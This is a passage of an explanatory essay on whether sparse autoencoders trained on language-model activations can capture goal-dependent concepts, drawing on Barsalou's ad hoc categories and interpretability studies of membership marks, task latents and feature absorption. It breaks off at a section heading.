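# Can sparse autoencoders capture concepts whose members change with the goal or prompt?

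## Concepts whose members change with the goal, and how sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It uses a fixed dictionary of directions, the same for every text the model reads. This suits many concepts. Whether a text is in French, for example, does not depend on why someone is reading it. Other concepts have no fixed list of members. "Fits the current goal" usually includes a photo album when the goal is to save things from a fire, and a water bottle instead when the goal is to pack for a hike. Can a fixed dictionary capture a concept like this, whose extension (the set of things it applies to) changes with the goal?

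Psychologists studied such concepts long before language models existed, and their work helps clarify the question.

### Categories that people build for a goal

The standard account is Barsalou (1983), *Ad hoc categories*, which described categories that people put together on the spot to serve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to take from a burning house. For his experiments, Barsalou defined an ad hoc category as one that most people rarely think of and that cuts across the way properties cluster in the world. Birds form a natural category because feathers usually occur with flight and nest-building. No such cluster of properties unites the children, dog, stereo and blanket that someone might take from a burning house. The dog has far more in common with mammals outside the category than with the stereo, so resemblance is a poor guide to membership. Only the goal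 explains why these items belong together.

In a 1982 paper, he separated the properties that always come to mind when a person thinks of a thing from those that come to mind only in some settings. "Basketball" always evokes roundness, but it evokes floating only when there is water nearby. In a 1985 paper, he asked what makes one member of a category a better example than another. For birds or fruit, it depends largely on family resemblance, meaning how similar a member is on average to the other members. For categories built around a goal, it depends on closeness to an ideal, a property that would serve the goal perfectly. The entry on ad hoc categories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives zero calories as the ideal for foods to eat on a diet, even though hardly any food has it. The same line of work produced the wider term "goal-derived category", which covers both ad hoc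 categories and those that regular use has made familiar. On this account, "food" is a goal-derived category, since it groups plants, animals and baked goods by what they do for an eater.

The last experiment of the 1983 paper tested whether a goal helps people recognize such a category. Barsalou gave 24 undergraduates fourteen sets of four items and asked them to name a category that covered each set. Eight sets came from ad hoc categories, three from common ones (fruit, birds, sports), and three were random words. Half of the students first read a short story that described a person's situation without naming the category. One set consisted of moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. These items seem unrelated without the story, in which a man named Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas. Students who had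 the stories rated the ad hoc sets 6.33 out of 7 for how easily a label came to them, against 4.29 for students without the stories. For common categories, the story made no real difference to ease (6.83 with it, 6.94 without). Six judges then grouped the students' labels by meaning. Twelve labels written with a story fell into slightly more than two distinct categories per set, and twelve written without one fell into nearly six.

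This study is small and uses hand-picked categories, and Barsalou claimed only that some categories behave this way. It measured whether people could find the category at all, not whether they moved the same item in and out of it as the goal changed. We hardly need an experiment to show that people do this, but we do need one for a language model.

A recall test in the same paper suggests that people store rather little of an ad hoc category in advance. Students studied 48 words in twelve groups of four. Those whose groups formed common categories later recalled at least one word from an average of 9.42 groups. Those with ad hoc categories averaged 7.33, the same as students whose groups were random. Barsalou suggested that people find the members of an ad hoc category by generating candidates and testing them. Someone who wants a restaurant with a view of the sunset runs through restaurants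 she already knows and checks each for large windows, a western exposure and nothing in the way. With practice, lookup replaces this checking. In work in progress that Barsalou cited, a week of repeated use gave ad hoc categories the same automatic links from item to category that common ones have. A language model could use either method, and the two would produce quite different patterns of activity in it.

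Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) went further in *Ad hoc cognition*, proposing that people may construct every concept and word meaning afresh each time they use it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry distinguishes this idea from Barsalou's. A person may represent birds differently on Monday and Tuesday while the set of birds stays the same, whereas in a goal-derived category the set itself changes. The distinction also matters for models, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might handle either kind of change but not the other.

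### Neither several senses nor blurred edges

A shifting extension is easy to confuse with two more familiar kinds of variation in meaning. The first is a word having several senses. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, depending on the sentence. Each sense has a stable extension, so a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can represent them with one direction for lenders and another for riversides.

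The other is graded typicality, where membership comes in degrees. In their review, *Cultural Evolution of Categorization*, Contreras Kallens, Dale and Smaldino (2018) note that people accept apples as better examples of fruit than tomatoes and argue over whether a spider or a fish counts as a pet. A single direction could represent these degrees by strength, with a large value for the apple and a modest one for the tomato.

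Goal-derived categories also have degrees of membership. In Barsalou's first experiment, twelve students ranked six items in each of eight ad hoc categories, and their rankings agreed at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed on the order even where they disagreed about which items belonged, such as whether moving to Reno is a way to escape the Mafia. So a researcher can't use graded membership to tell which kind of concept she has. Instead, she can change only the goal, keeping the item and the sense of the word fixed, and see whether the right answer to "is this a member?" changes. If it does, it is a case of context-dependent membership.

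Each goal can be treated as having its own concept with a fairly steady list of members, such as "things to save from a fire" or "things to carry on a hike". On this view, no concept's members change, and a model may well hold a dedicated concept for a familiar goal. But Barsalou pointed out that the number of such categories is indefinitely large, so a dictionary of any fixed size cannot give each one its own direction. It could instead hold one direction for "fits the current goal", a concept whose members do change with the goal.

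### What a model holds at one token

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, a vector that often has several thousand numbers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to.

Feed-forward blocks and attention heads both add to the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to the activation at one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. At the position receiving information, a head multiplies the activation by a learned matrix to get a query. At each position it might draw from, it multiplies the activation by a second matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query and key determines how much weight that position gets, and the head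 then adds a weighted mixture of content from those positions to the residual stream. In a typical language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so word order affects whether an item's activation can reflect the goal. The activation at "album" can carry information about the fire if the prompt mentions the fire first, but not if the goal comes after the list of items.

Most work on SAEs rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each feature as a direction and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write this as

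h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where h is the activation, each w is a feature's direction and each f is its value on the current input. Their examples of features are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". There are usually taken to be more features than dimensions, a condition that researchers call superposition, so the directions have to overlap, and reading one feature off picks up some of its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once, a threshold can cut most of this interference away. In the survey's smallest example two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

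The formula allows a feature for "fits the current goal", because the value f can depend on the whole input, including the goal. But an earlier part of the network must compute that value before it can appear in the sum. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to hold them.

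### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

An SAE receives one activation x and tries to rebuild it from a few parts. The encoder turns x into a list of values z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, c and b are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the SAE. Each latent has a row of E, which determines when it fires, and a column of D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The columns of D form the dictionary, which usually has many times more columns than x has entries. The latents that fire on a given activation are that activation's active set.

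In the classic version, training lowers the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error pushes the SAE to reconstruct x accurately. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Suppose x contains a direction of strength m that overlaps with nothing else, and one latent has a decoder direction of length 1 pointing exactly along it. The best value z for that latent minimises (m − z)² + λz, which gives z = m − λ/2, or zero if m is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every active latent somewhat too weak, and a direction that is weak in x may not be represented by any latent.

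The three common designs differ mainly in σ. Take three latents whose encoder outputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 3.0.

- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so all three fire. Sparsity then depends on the penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest outputs and zeroes the others. With k = 1, only the third latent fires. This fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty on their size.
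- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes the output unchanged if it clears the threshold. With thresholds of 0.5, the second and third fire, at 0.9 and 3.0. Training usually penalises the number of active latents here, which avoids the shrinkage.

In all three designs, the encoder takes a single activation vector as input, so the SAE can use information from earlier text only if the model has already encoded it in that vector. The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers name latents after training by looking at the texts that activate them.

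### What it would take to capture a shifting concept

Because SAE features are named after training, a loose standard of success is easy to meet. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. "Capture" therefore needs a stricter meaning, and it is reasonable to require three things.

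A small fixed set of latents must pick out the members in each context. For example, the same latents should mark the photo album when the goal is to save things from a fire, and the water bottle when the goal is to go on a hike.

The same set of latents must also work in contexts that were not used to choose it. If a researcher selects latents using fires and hikes, those latents should also mark the things worth selling when the context is a garage sale. Without this test, a handful of memorised pairings would pass.

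Finally, altering those latents must change how the model sorts the items. If someone turns off the membership mark in the album's activation and the model still lists the album among the things to rescue, the latents tracked membership but the model didn't rely on them. Shi and colleagues point out more generally in their survey that a feature people can describe well in words is not necessarily one the network uses.

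### Why a sum of goal and item is not enough

Two goals and two items are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the activation at the item's token is just the sum of a goal vector and an item vector. A latent's encoder row turns this activation into a score, which is the sum of a contribution from the goal and one from the item. Let F and H be the contributions of the fire and the hike, and A and B those of the album and the bottle.

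| | Photo album | Water bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Save from a fire | F + A (member) | F + B (not a member) |
| Carry on a hike | H + A (not a member) | H + B (member) |

The two member cells add up to F + A + H + B, and the two non-member cells add up to F + B + H + A, which is the same total. If a threshold t had both members above it and both non-members at or below it, the members would total more than 2t and the non-members at most 2t. Since the totals are equal, no such threshold exists. This holds for any encoder row and any number of activation dimensions.

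For example, let F = 2, H = 1, A = 3 and B = 1. The album in the fire scores 5 and the bottle on the hike scores 2, but the two wrong pairings, the album on the hike and the bottle in the fire, score 4 and 3. Any threshold low enough to include the bottle on the hike also includes both wrong pairings. This pattern is exclusive-or, the textbook example of a function that a single linear classifier cannot learn.

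Two latents together can cover members that a single latent cannot. In the example, one latent with a threshold of 4.5 isolates the album in the fire, and a second with different weights can isolate the bottle on the hike. But this scheme is a lookup table, with a separate latent for each pairing of goal and item. A hundred goals and a thousand items make 100,000 pairings, and a latent for one pairing doesn't help with any other, so the scheme passes the first test of capture but fails the second.

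TopK offers a subtler way around this limit, because its cut-off depends on the strength of the other latents. With k = 1, a latent of constant strength can win on both member pairings if two other latents each exceed it on only one of the two wrong pairings. This solution still relies on a list of pairings, but the list contains the non-members. Training on reconstruction doesn't particularly favour it when k is at least 2, because one latent per goal and one per item already reconstruct the sum exactly.

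A single latent can succeed if the model also adds a membership flag, a third vector v that is added to the activation only when the item fits the goal. An encoder row that points along v, and at right angles to the goal and item vectors, then gives a high score for both members and zero for both non-members. A latent with a fixed threshold can succeed only if the model has already combined goal and item in some way that goes beyond adding them, which means it has already computed membership or something close to it.

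This gives researchers a quick check to run before they train an SAE. They can add the activations of the two member cases and subtract those of the two non-member cases. If the result is zero, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can separate members from non-members at that layer. A nonzero result proves much less, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any four points. Even a slight accidental interaction between goal and item would be enough to make them separable. Only a boundary that also holds for new items and new goals is evidence of a concept.

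### Where a model could hold membership

The simplest possibility is a flag on the item. Attention brings the goal forward to the item's token, a feed-forward block combines it with the item, and the model adds a direction v to the residual stream. For this to be a single flag, v must be the same for fires, hikes and garage sales. The goal must also come before the item in the text.

The model could instead compute membership at a later token, where it has to answer, by comparing a query with each item's key. The album's activation would then describe the album without referring to any goal. Suppose each key has two entries, one for being irreplaceable and one for being useful outdoors, so that the album's key is (1, 0) and the bottle's is (0, 1). The fire produces the query (1, 0) and the hike produces (0, 1). The dot product of query and key is 1 for each member and 0 for each non-member.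 This multiplies the goal with the item, which a sum doesn't do. Attention heads called filter heads seem to work roughly this way. If membership is computed this way, an SAE at the album's token would find no membership flag, however well it was trained. This mechanism is also the closest match to Barsalou's account, in which people generate candidates and test each one.

The remaining possibility is that the prompt rearranges the items' activations relative to one another. A prompt about a fire might spread them out by how hard they are to replace, and one about a hike by weight and use. Within either prompt, a simple boundary would separate members from the rest, but its direction would differ between prompts, so a latent fitted to the fire prompt may be useless on the hike prompt.

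Four views about SAEs and shifting concepts build on these possibilities. The first is that the model marks members with a common flag, which a fixed dictionary can find. The second is that the model has such concepts as single features, but the penalties used in SAE training break them into pieces. The third is that a direction's role depends on the preceding text, so a dictionary must take into account the context as well as the current activation. The fourth is that the model computes membership only when a task requires it, and never stores the answer as a feature that a dictionary could contain.

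## The view that the model marks members and a fixed dictionary can find the mark

On the first of the four views, a model marks the members of a concept with a flag. The items that carry the flag change with the goal, but the flag's direction stays the same, so a fixed dictionary needs only one latent for it.

There is good reason to expect models to mark members, because the later layers usually have to do something with them whatever the goal, such as count them, name them or choose one. If all members carry the same mark, one attention head that detects it can serve every goal. An SAE should also learn the mark easily, since it is trained to reconstruct any direction that is strong and common enough. A mark that means "this item fits the question" should be common, because it applies wherever a question comes before its possible answers in text.

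Researchers can also test this view by subtracting an item's activation when it is not a member from its activation when it is. If the view is right, the difference should be roughly the same for every item and every goal.

### A mark on objects in an image

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) reports a test much like this one on two models that take both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. These models turn an image into a series of tokens and process them alongside the text. The researchers put the text first so that the image tokens could draw on the question. Most of the images were synthetic and showed three objects that all differed in colour and shape, such as a red heart or a green triangle. Each object took up sixteen tokens.

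Song and colleagues used three tasks. The counting task asks how many shapes have some property, such as being red. The yes/no task asks whether the image contains a certain kind of shape, such as a circle. The spatial task asks which shape is in a certain position relative to another, such as above the green square. They call an object that fits the question a referent. A red heart is a referent when the question is about red shapes but not when it is about blue ones, so these tasks are simple cases of context-dependent membership.

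For each task and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell referents from other objects. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. A linear probe couldn't sort the objects reliably if the activation were only a sum of goal and item, so the rise suggests that the model combines the two partway through. They also replaced the question with an empty string, a description of the objects in the image, or a description of objects that weren't there. With these control prompts, the probes stayed at chance in every layer, which rules out shortcuts in the images, such as referents being red more often than other objects. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because nothing in those prompts indicates which object the question would have picked out.

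A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Song and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers. They ran the model on the same image with two different questions and computed

v = average of (activation of an object as a referent − activation of the same object as a non-referent)

The object is the same on both sides, so most of its own representation cancels out. Averaging over many images and questions should also remove most of what is specific to one question. If the model uses a common flag, v should be close to it.

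They then added v to some objects and subtracted it from others. For example, if the model is asked to count the green shapes in an image that contains one, adding v to a blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2, and subtracting v from the green shape should change it to 0. In the spatial task, they tried to make the model name the wrong object by adding v to that object and subtracting it from the correct one.

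The researchers measured success only on examples the model had answered correctly before the intervention. The interventions worked about 60% of the time on counting and nearly always on the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length did worse. A large random vector could sometimes turn a 1 into a 0, probably just by damaging the object's representation, so they kept the steering below the strength at which this began.

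The best evidence for a common flag is that a vector v from one task usually worked on the others, although the spatial vector did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the synthetic images also worked on 100 photographs of everyday scenes. There, vectors from a different task did less well than vectors from the same task but still far outperformed random ones.

Some results fit the view less well. Song and colleagues take the lower success rate on counting as a sign that not every task relies entirely on this signal. They also included negated pairs, such as "How many circle shapes?" and "How many not circle shapes?", when they computed v. For InternVL3, this gave poor vectors on counting and yes/no tasks, so they left those pairs out. A common flag should move to the other objects when the question is negated. Perhaps InternVL3 marks the objects that have the property named in the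 question, whether or not they satisfy the question. It may also just handle negation badly.

The goals in this study were much simpler than Barsalou's. Colour, shape and position are visible in the image, whereas a photo album does not look irreplaceable. Matching "red" to a red heart may be much easier than working out what someone would want to save from a fire.

The study also did not use an SAE, so it provides evidence that a mark exists but not that a dictionary would find it. Song and colleagues computed a separate v for each layer and steered across fifteen consecutive layers at a time, whereas an SAE latent usually belongs to one layer. In a follow-up, researchers could train an SAE on a middle layer, use the yes/no task to choose latents that turn on when an object becomes a referent, and test those latents on the spatial task. Setting them to zero would then show whether the model's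 answers depend on them.

### Stronger properties on the chosen object

The same study found that a goal also changes the rest of an object's representation. Song and colleagues used images without text to build a direction for each colour and shape, averaging the activations of all objects that had it and subtracting the average over all objects. They then measured how far an object's activation extended along each direction under different prompts.

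The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" mainly strengthened the shape directions, and the matching prompt about colour mainly strengthened the colour directions. When two objects overlapped, asking about the one in front strengthened the directions for both its colour and its shape, even though the prompt named neither. Directions for colours and shapes that were not in the image barely changed. In the spatial task, this strengthening began several layers after a probe could first identify which object the prompt referred to. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first finds the relevant object and then strengthens the directions for its properties.

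To test whether this strengthening affects the answer, they froze the referent's activations from a given layer onwards. The model became less confident in the right colour or shape, even when they froze only the last layers. This test doesn't isolate the strengthening, because freezing stops all further processing at that object. In a more targeted test, they added or subtracted a colour or shape direction. This changed the model's confidence much more when they did it at the referent than at the other object.

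An SAE could represent this strengthening with its existing latents, by giving the "red" latent a higher value on the referent. But a high value could mean either that the question is about this object or that the object is a very clear example of red. The latents that strengthen also vary with the object and the question. So strengthening alone doesn't give researchers a small fixed set of latents that identifies the members, and they would still need a latent for the flag.

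### Latents that detect and carry out a task

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used SAEs, mainly on the language model Gemma 1 2B, to study prompts that show a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model should continue with "slow". Earlier researchers had averaged the model's activations at the arrows over many prompts for the same task. Adding this average, called a task vector, at the arrow in a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

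Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to break task vectors into SAE latents. Passing a task vector through the SAE gave more than ten active latents on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original. One problem is that a task vector is an average of many activations, while the SAE had learned from single ones. So they developed a method called task vector cleaning. It starts with the SAE's own latent values θ and uses the decoder to turn them into a vector. It adds this vector at the arrow in prompts without examples, then adjusts θ to reduce

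L = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

where L_NLL is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the latent values. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active latents and kept most of the effect.

Since this method uses the right answers to choose latents, it mostly shows that the dictionary contains useful directions. But the latents it found also fire on ordinary text. Execution latents, found at layer 12, fire just before the model has to complete a task. The antonym latent, for example, fires on "and" in "hot and cold". In the example prompts, about 90% of these latents' activation was on arrows. Adding a single execution latent to a prompt without examples usually improved one task and did little for unrelated ones. Translation tasks overlapped, and some shared a general translation latent.

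One layer earlier, the researchers found detection latents, which fire on the word that completes a task. About 97% of their activation was on the answers in the examples. When the researchers removed a task's main detection latent, the matching execution latent usually became much weaker, even with attention patterns held fixed. The link was unusually weak for two of the 23 tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Subtracting latents from prompts that contained examples lowered accuracy, but the losses were much less specific to one task than the gains from adding latents.

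These experiments show that SAE latents can represent a goal given only in the prompt, and that the model uses these latents. But representing the goal is different from representing which items satisfy it. A latent for "save things from a fire" could fire strongly at the end of the prompt without marking the album as a member and the bottle as a nonmember.

Detection latents come closer to marking members. The antonym detector seems to respond to a word's relation to an earlier word, so it might fire on "cold" after "hot" but not after "ice". Membership would then depend on context within a single task. But each task has its own detectors, so one chosen for antonyms would not help with countries. For some tasks in Gemma 1 2B, no single detector covered the whole task. Professions, for example, were split among several narrow latents, including one for journalism. Kharlapenko and colleagues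 attribute this to the limits of their SAEs.

### Latents for "correct answer"

The most direct evidence comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked the model when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The researchers wanted to know why its attention heads fetched the letter from that option rather than another.

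Since a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, writing each activation as a sum of SAE latents turns the score into a sum too:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the value of latent i at the query position, bⱼ is the value of latent j at the other position, dᵢ and dⱼ are their decoder directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The full formula also has terms for constants and for the SAE's reconstruction error. The largest terms show which pairs of latents most increase the head's attention to the other position.

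On this prompt, the important terms involved "correct answer" latents on option B. The heads tended to attend to these latents anyway, and did so more strongly when latents at the asking position indicated a multiple-choice question. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" latents on B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed.

This is very close to what the first view predicts. The latents come from a fixed dictionary, they fire on the item that fits the question, and the model relies on them to choose. "Correct answer" could also cover many goals, since "which of these would you save from a fire?" is also a question with options.

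This result comes from a single question, though. A good next step would be to keep the three years but ask when the American Civil War ended. The same latents should then fire on 1865 and not on 1945. Showing that the latents capture a shifting concept would require many swaps like this, including some with new goals.

The researchers could only partly explain how the model computes this mark. They traced it to latents for the end of World War II in the question and to latents for "1945" in the context of the war's end. The rest of the computation ran through parts of the activations that the SAEs did not reconstruct. So the mark may be general, but the model seems to compute it partly from latents that are specific to one question and answer.

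In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. They found one group of attention heads that responds when the stated property matches the object and another that responds when it does not. "Correct answer" latents appeared further along the path to "Yes". Swapping a "yellow" latent for a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Their use for both colours and sums makes a common flag plausible, although the researchers say they need more work to establish how general these heads are.

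### Other latents that follow the context

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whatever a text is about. These latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering towards one latent usually moved the model's continuation towards the idea that latent had tracked in that text.

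A language model judged which latent's examples each continuation matched. For the best pairs, it found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. If they are right that the meaning depends on the text, a fixed dictionary can hold a latent for "the idea that is active now". But a researcher would have to study each new text to find out which idea the latent stands for, so it is not yet a membership flag.

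Whether a worked example is useful in a prompt also depends on the question that follows it. *PULSE* (2026) describes a method that compares sets of examples and learns which SAE latents go with the more useful ones. Using these latents to choose examples improved results on classification, generation and reasoning tasks. This is weaker evidence than a single latent that marked useful examples everywhere would be, because the method uses a weighted group of latents that were only "partially transferable".

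*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents to detect claims that the documents given to a model do not support. One set of documents may support a claim that another set does not. The detector performs well on several benchmarks, but it might partly rely on how unsupported claims tend to sound. Testing the same claims with different documents would show whether it does.

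Even a latent that closely tracks the members may have no effect on the model's output. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on transformers trained to do modular arithmetic. Three to five of several hundred latents closely tracked task features such as the number or positions of marked tokens, but setting these latents to zero barely affected accuracy. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, but these latents still fail the causal requirement for capture.

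### When the question comes after the items

A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues from word order that "correct answer" latents are not the main way models handle multiple choice. If the options come first, the model has no question to check them against. Putting the question first isn't always enough either. When the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first hand until it has seen the second.

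The post's author then compared the two orders in Llama 3 models. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered 98.6% correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The attention heads that contributed most directly to the right answer were nearly the same for both orders. Since a mark on the options can't work when the options come first, the author concludes that the models mainly use some other method in both cases.

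The author selected only combinations of model and question set with at least 90% accuracy both when the question came first and when the options did, which are the cases where a mark is least likely to matter. Elsewhere the order mattered a great deal. On one question set, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first. The author acknowledges that the same heads could take part in both methods. They might use a mark when there is one and otherwise compare each option with the question directly. The results are therefore compatible with a mark that helps when the question comes first, but the mark seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

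Some models don't mark members even when word order allows it. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) examines three models that read a search query and a document together and score the document's relevance. Each token can draw on both earlier and later text, so the document's tokens could carry a mark for relevance. Instead, the query's tokens gather information from the document and pass the relevance signal to a special token that produces the score. An SAE trained only on the document's tokens could miss this signal even if the model ranks documents well. However, these models score one document at a time, so distinguishing between items is less necessary for them than for a model that chooses from a list.

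## The view that training penalties break up concepts the model does hold

On the second view, the main obstacle is that the training loss doesn't require one latent per feature. A model could have a clean membership flag along a direction v, but the dictionary with the lowest loss would spread v across many narrower latents. A researcher who looked through the latents one at a time would not find one that means "member".

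If this view is right, a linear probe trained on labelled activations should identify a concept's members well, while the best few latents should miss some of them, and miss more as the dictionary gets wider or sparser. Researchers have found this pattern, but mainly with concepts whose members never change.

### One concept, many latents

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on the feed-forward block of a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One fired mostly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for base64. The researchers called this feature splitting. The three latents reflect real differences between strings, which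 the SAE learned without labels.

One of their dictionaries also had more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Smaller dictionaries tended to have latents for a context or for a token, and larger ones had latents for a token in a context. Bricken and colleagues suggest treating such latents as a family with two parameters, the context and the token. This closely parallels a family of latents for goals and items. The finer latents also raise the probability of different words. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing favours words like "denominator", while one for "the" in machine learning texts favours "dataset" and "classifier".

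Their explanation is that the model has clusters of very similar features, which a small dictionary groups together and a large one separates. If so, splitting is mostly useful. But a dictionary can also split features that have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, which gave only two features to recover. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. In the language model GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a simple two-way attribute spread over at least ten latents, which fired on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme. If the training penalty broke up a membership flag, the pieces might look much like these latents.

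### Holes in a general latent

Sometimes a general latent survives and seems to work, but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption". They studied it with first letters because it is easy to check whether a word starts with S. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and compared it with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. No SAE did as well as the probes.

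One SAE at layer 3 had a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. It fired on most S words, but on "short" a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the S probe, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe.

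To measure how often this happens, they first had to rule out ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. For each letter, they built up a small set of latents, counting another latent as a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then took the words that the linear probe classified correctly but that activated no latent in the set, and estimated how much each active latent affected the model's answer on those words. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the second-largest effect by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

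Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Shi and colleagues put the mean rates at up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also caution that the Chanin team set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how many false positives resulted. Chanin and colleagues expect the measure to undercount absorption, since it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the general latent fires weakly.

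The measure also stops working at layer 18, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changes at the word have little effect. A test for an absorbed membership flag could fail for the same reason, since probes in the image experiments by Song and colleagues identified the relevant objects best in the middle to late layers.

### Why absorption lowers the penalty

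Let w₁ be the direction of a general feature and w₂ the direction of a specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. The specific feature implies the general one, as "short" implies "starts with S", so the activation can only be 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Let p be the probability that it is w₁ and q the probability that it is w₁ + w₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two ReLU latents, no bias terms, and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption.

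| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Specific latent | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

When the activation is w₁, the latents take the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. When it is w₁ + w₂, they take the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is also exact, whatever δ is. The average sparsity penalty, leaving out λ, is

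p + q(2 − δ)

It falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1, the general latent does not activate whenever the specific feature is present, and the specific latent's decoder supplies both directions.

This argument has a loophole, because the specific latent's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, and an SAE can always lower its penalty by pairing long decoder directions with small latent values. Many SAEs therefore fix the length at 1. The specific latent then needs the value √(1 + δ²), and the penalty when both features are present is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls, from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for features of any strength. For two parts of strength a and b, the penalty is a + b with separate latents and √(a² + b²) with a merged latent. TopK has no penalty on size, but a merged latent takes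 up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves room to reconstruct something else.

Shi and colleagues point out that the derivation compares only SAEs within this family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. But the same pattern appeared when Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features.

A weaker form of absorption occurred when the specific feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. This case is probably closer to shifting concepts, because few items are members under every goal. A passport, for example, is something to take in most, but not all, of the lists that mention one. A "passport" latent could absorb part of the membership signal, so that a "member" latent fires more weakly on passports than on other members. A researcher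 who used one threshold for all items might then miss the passport.

### The album and the bottle with a flag

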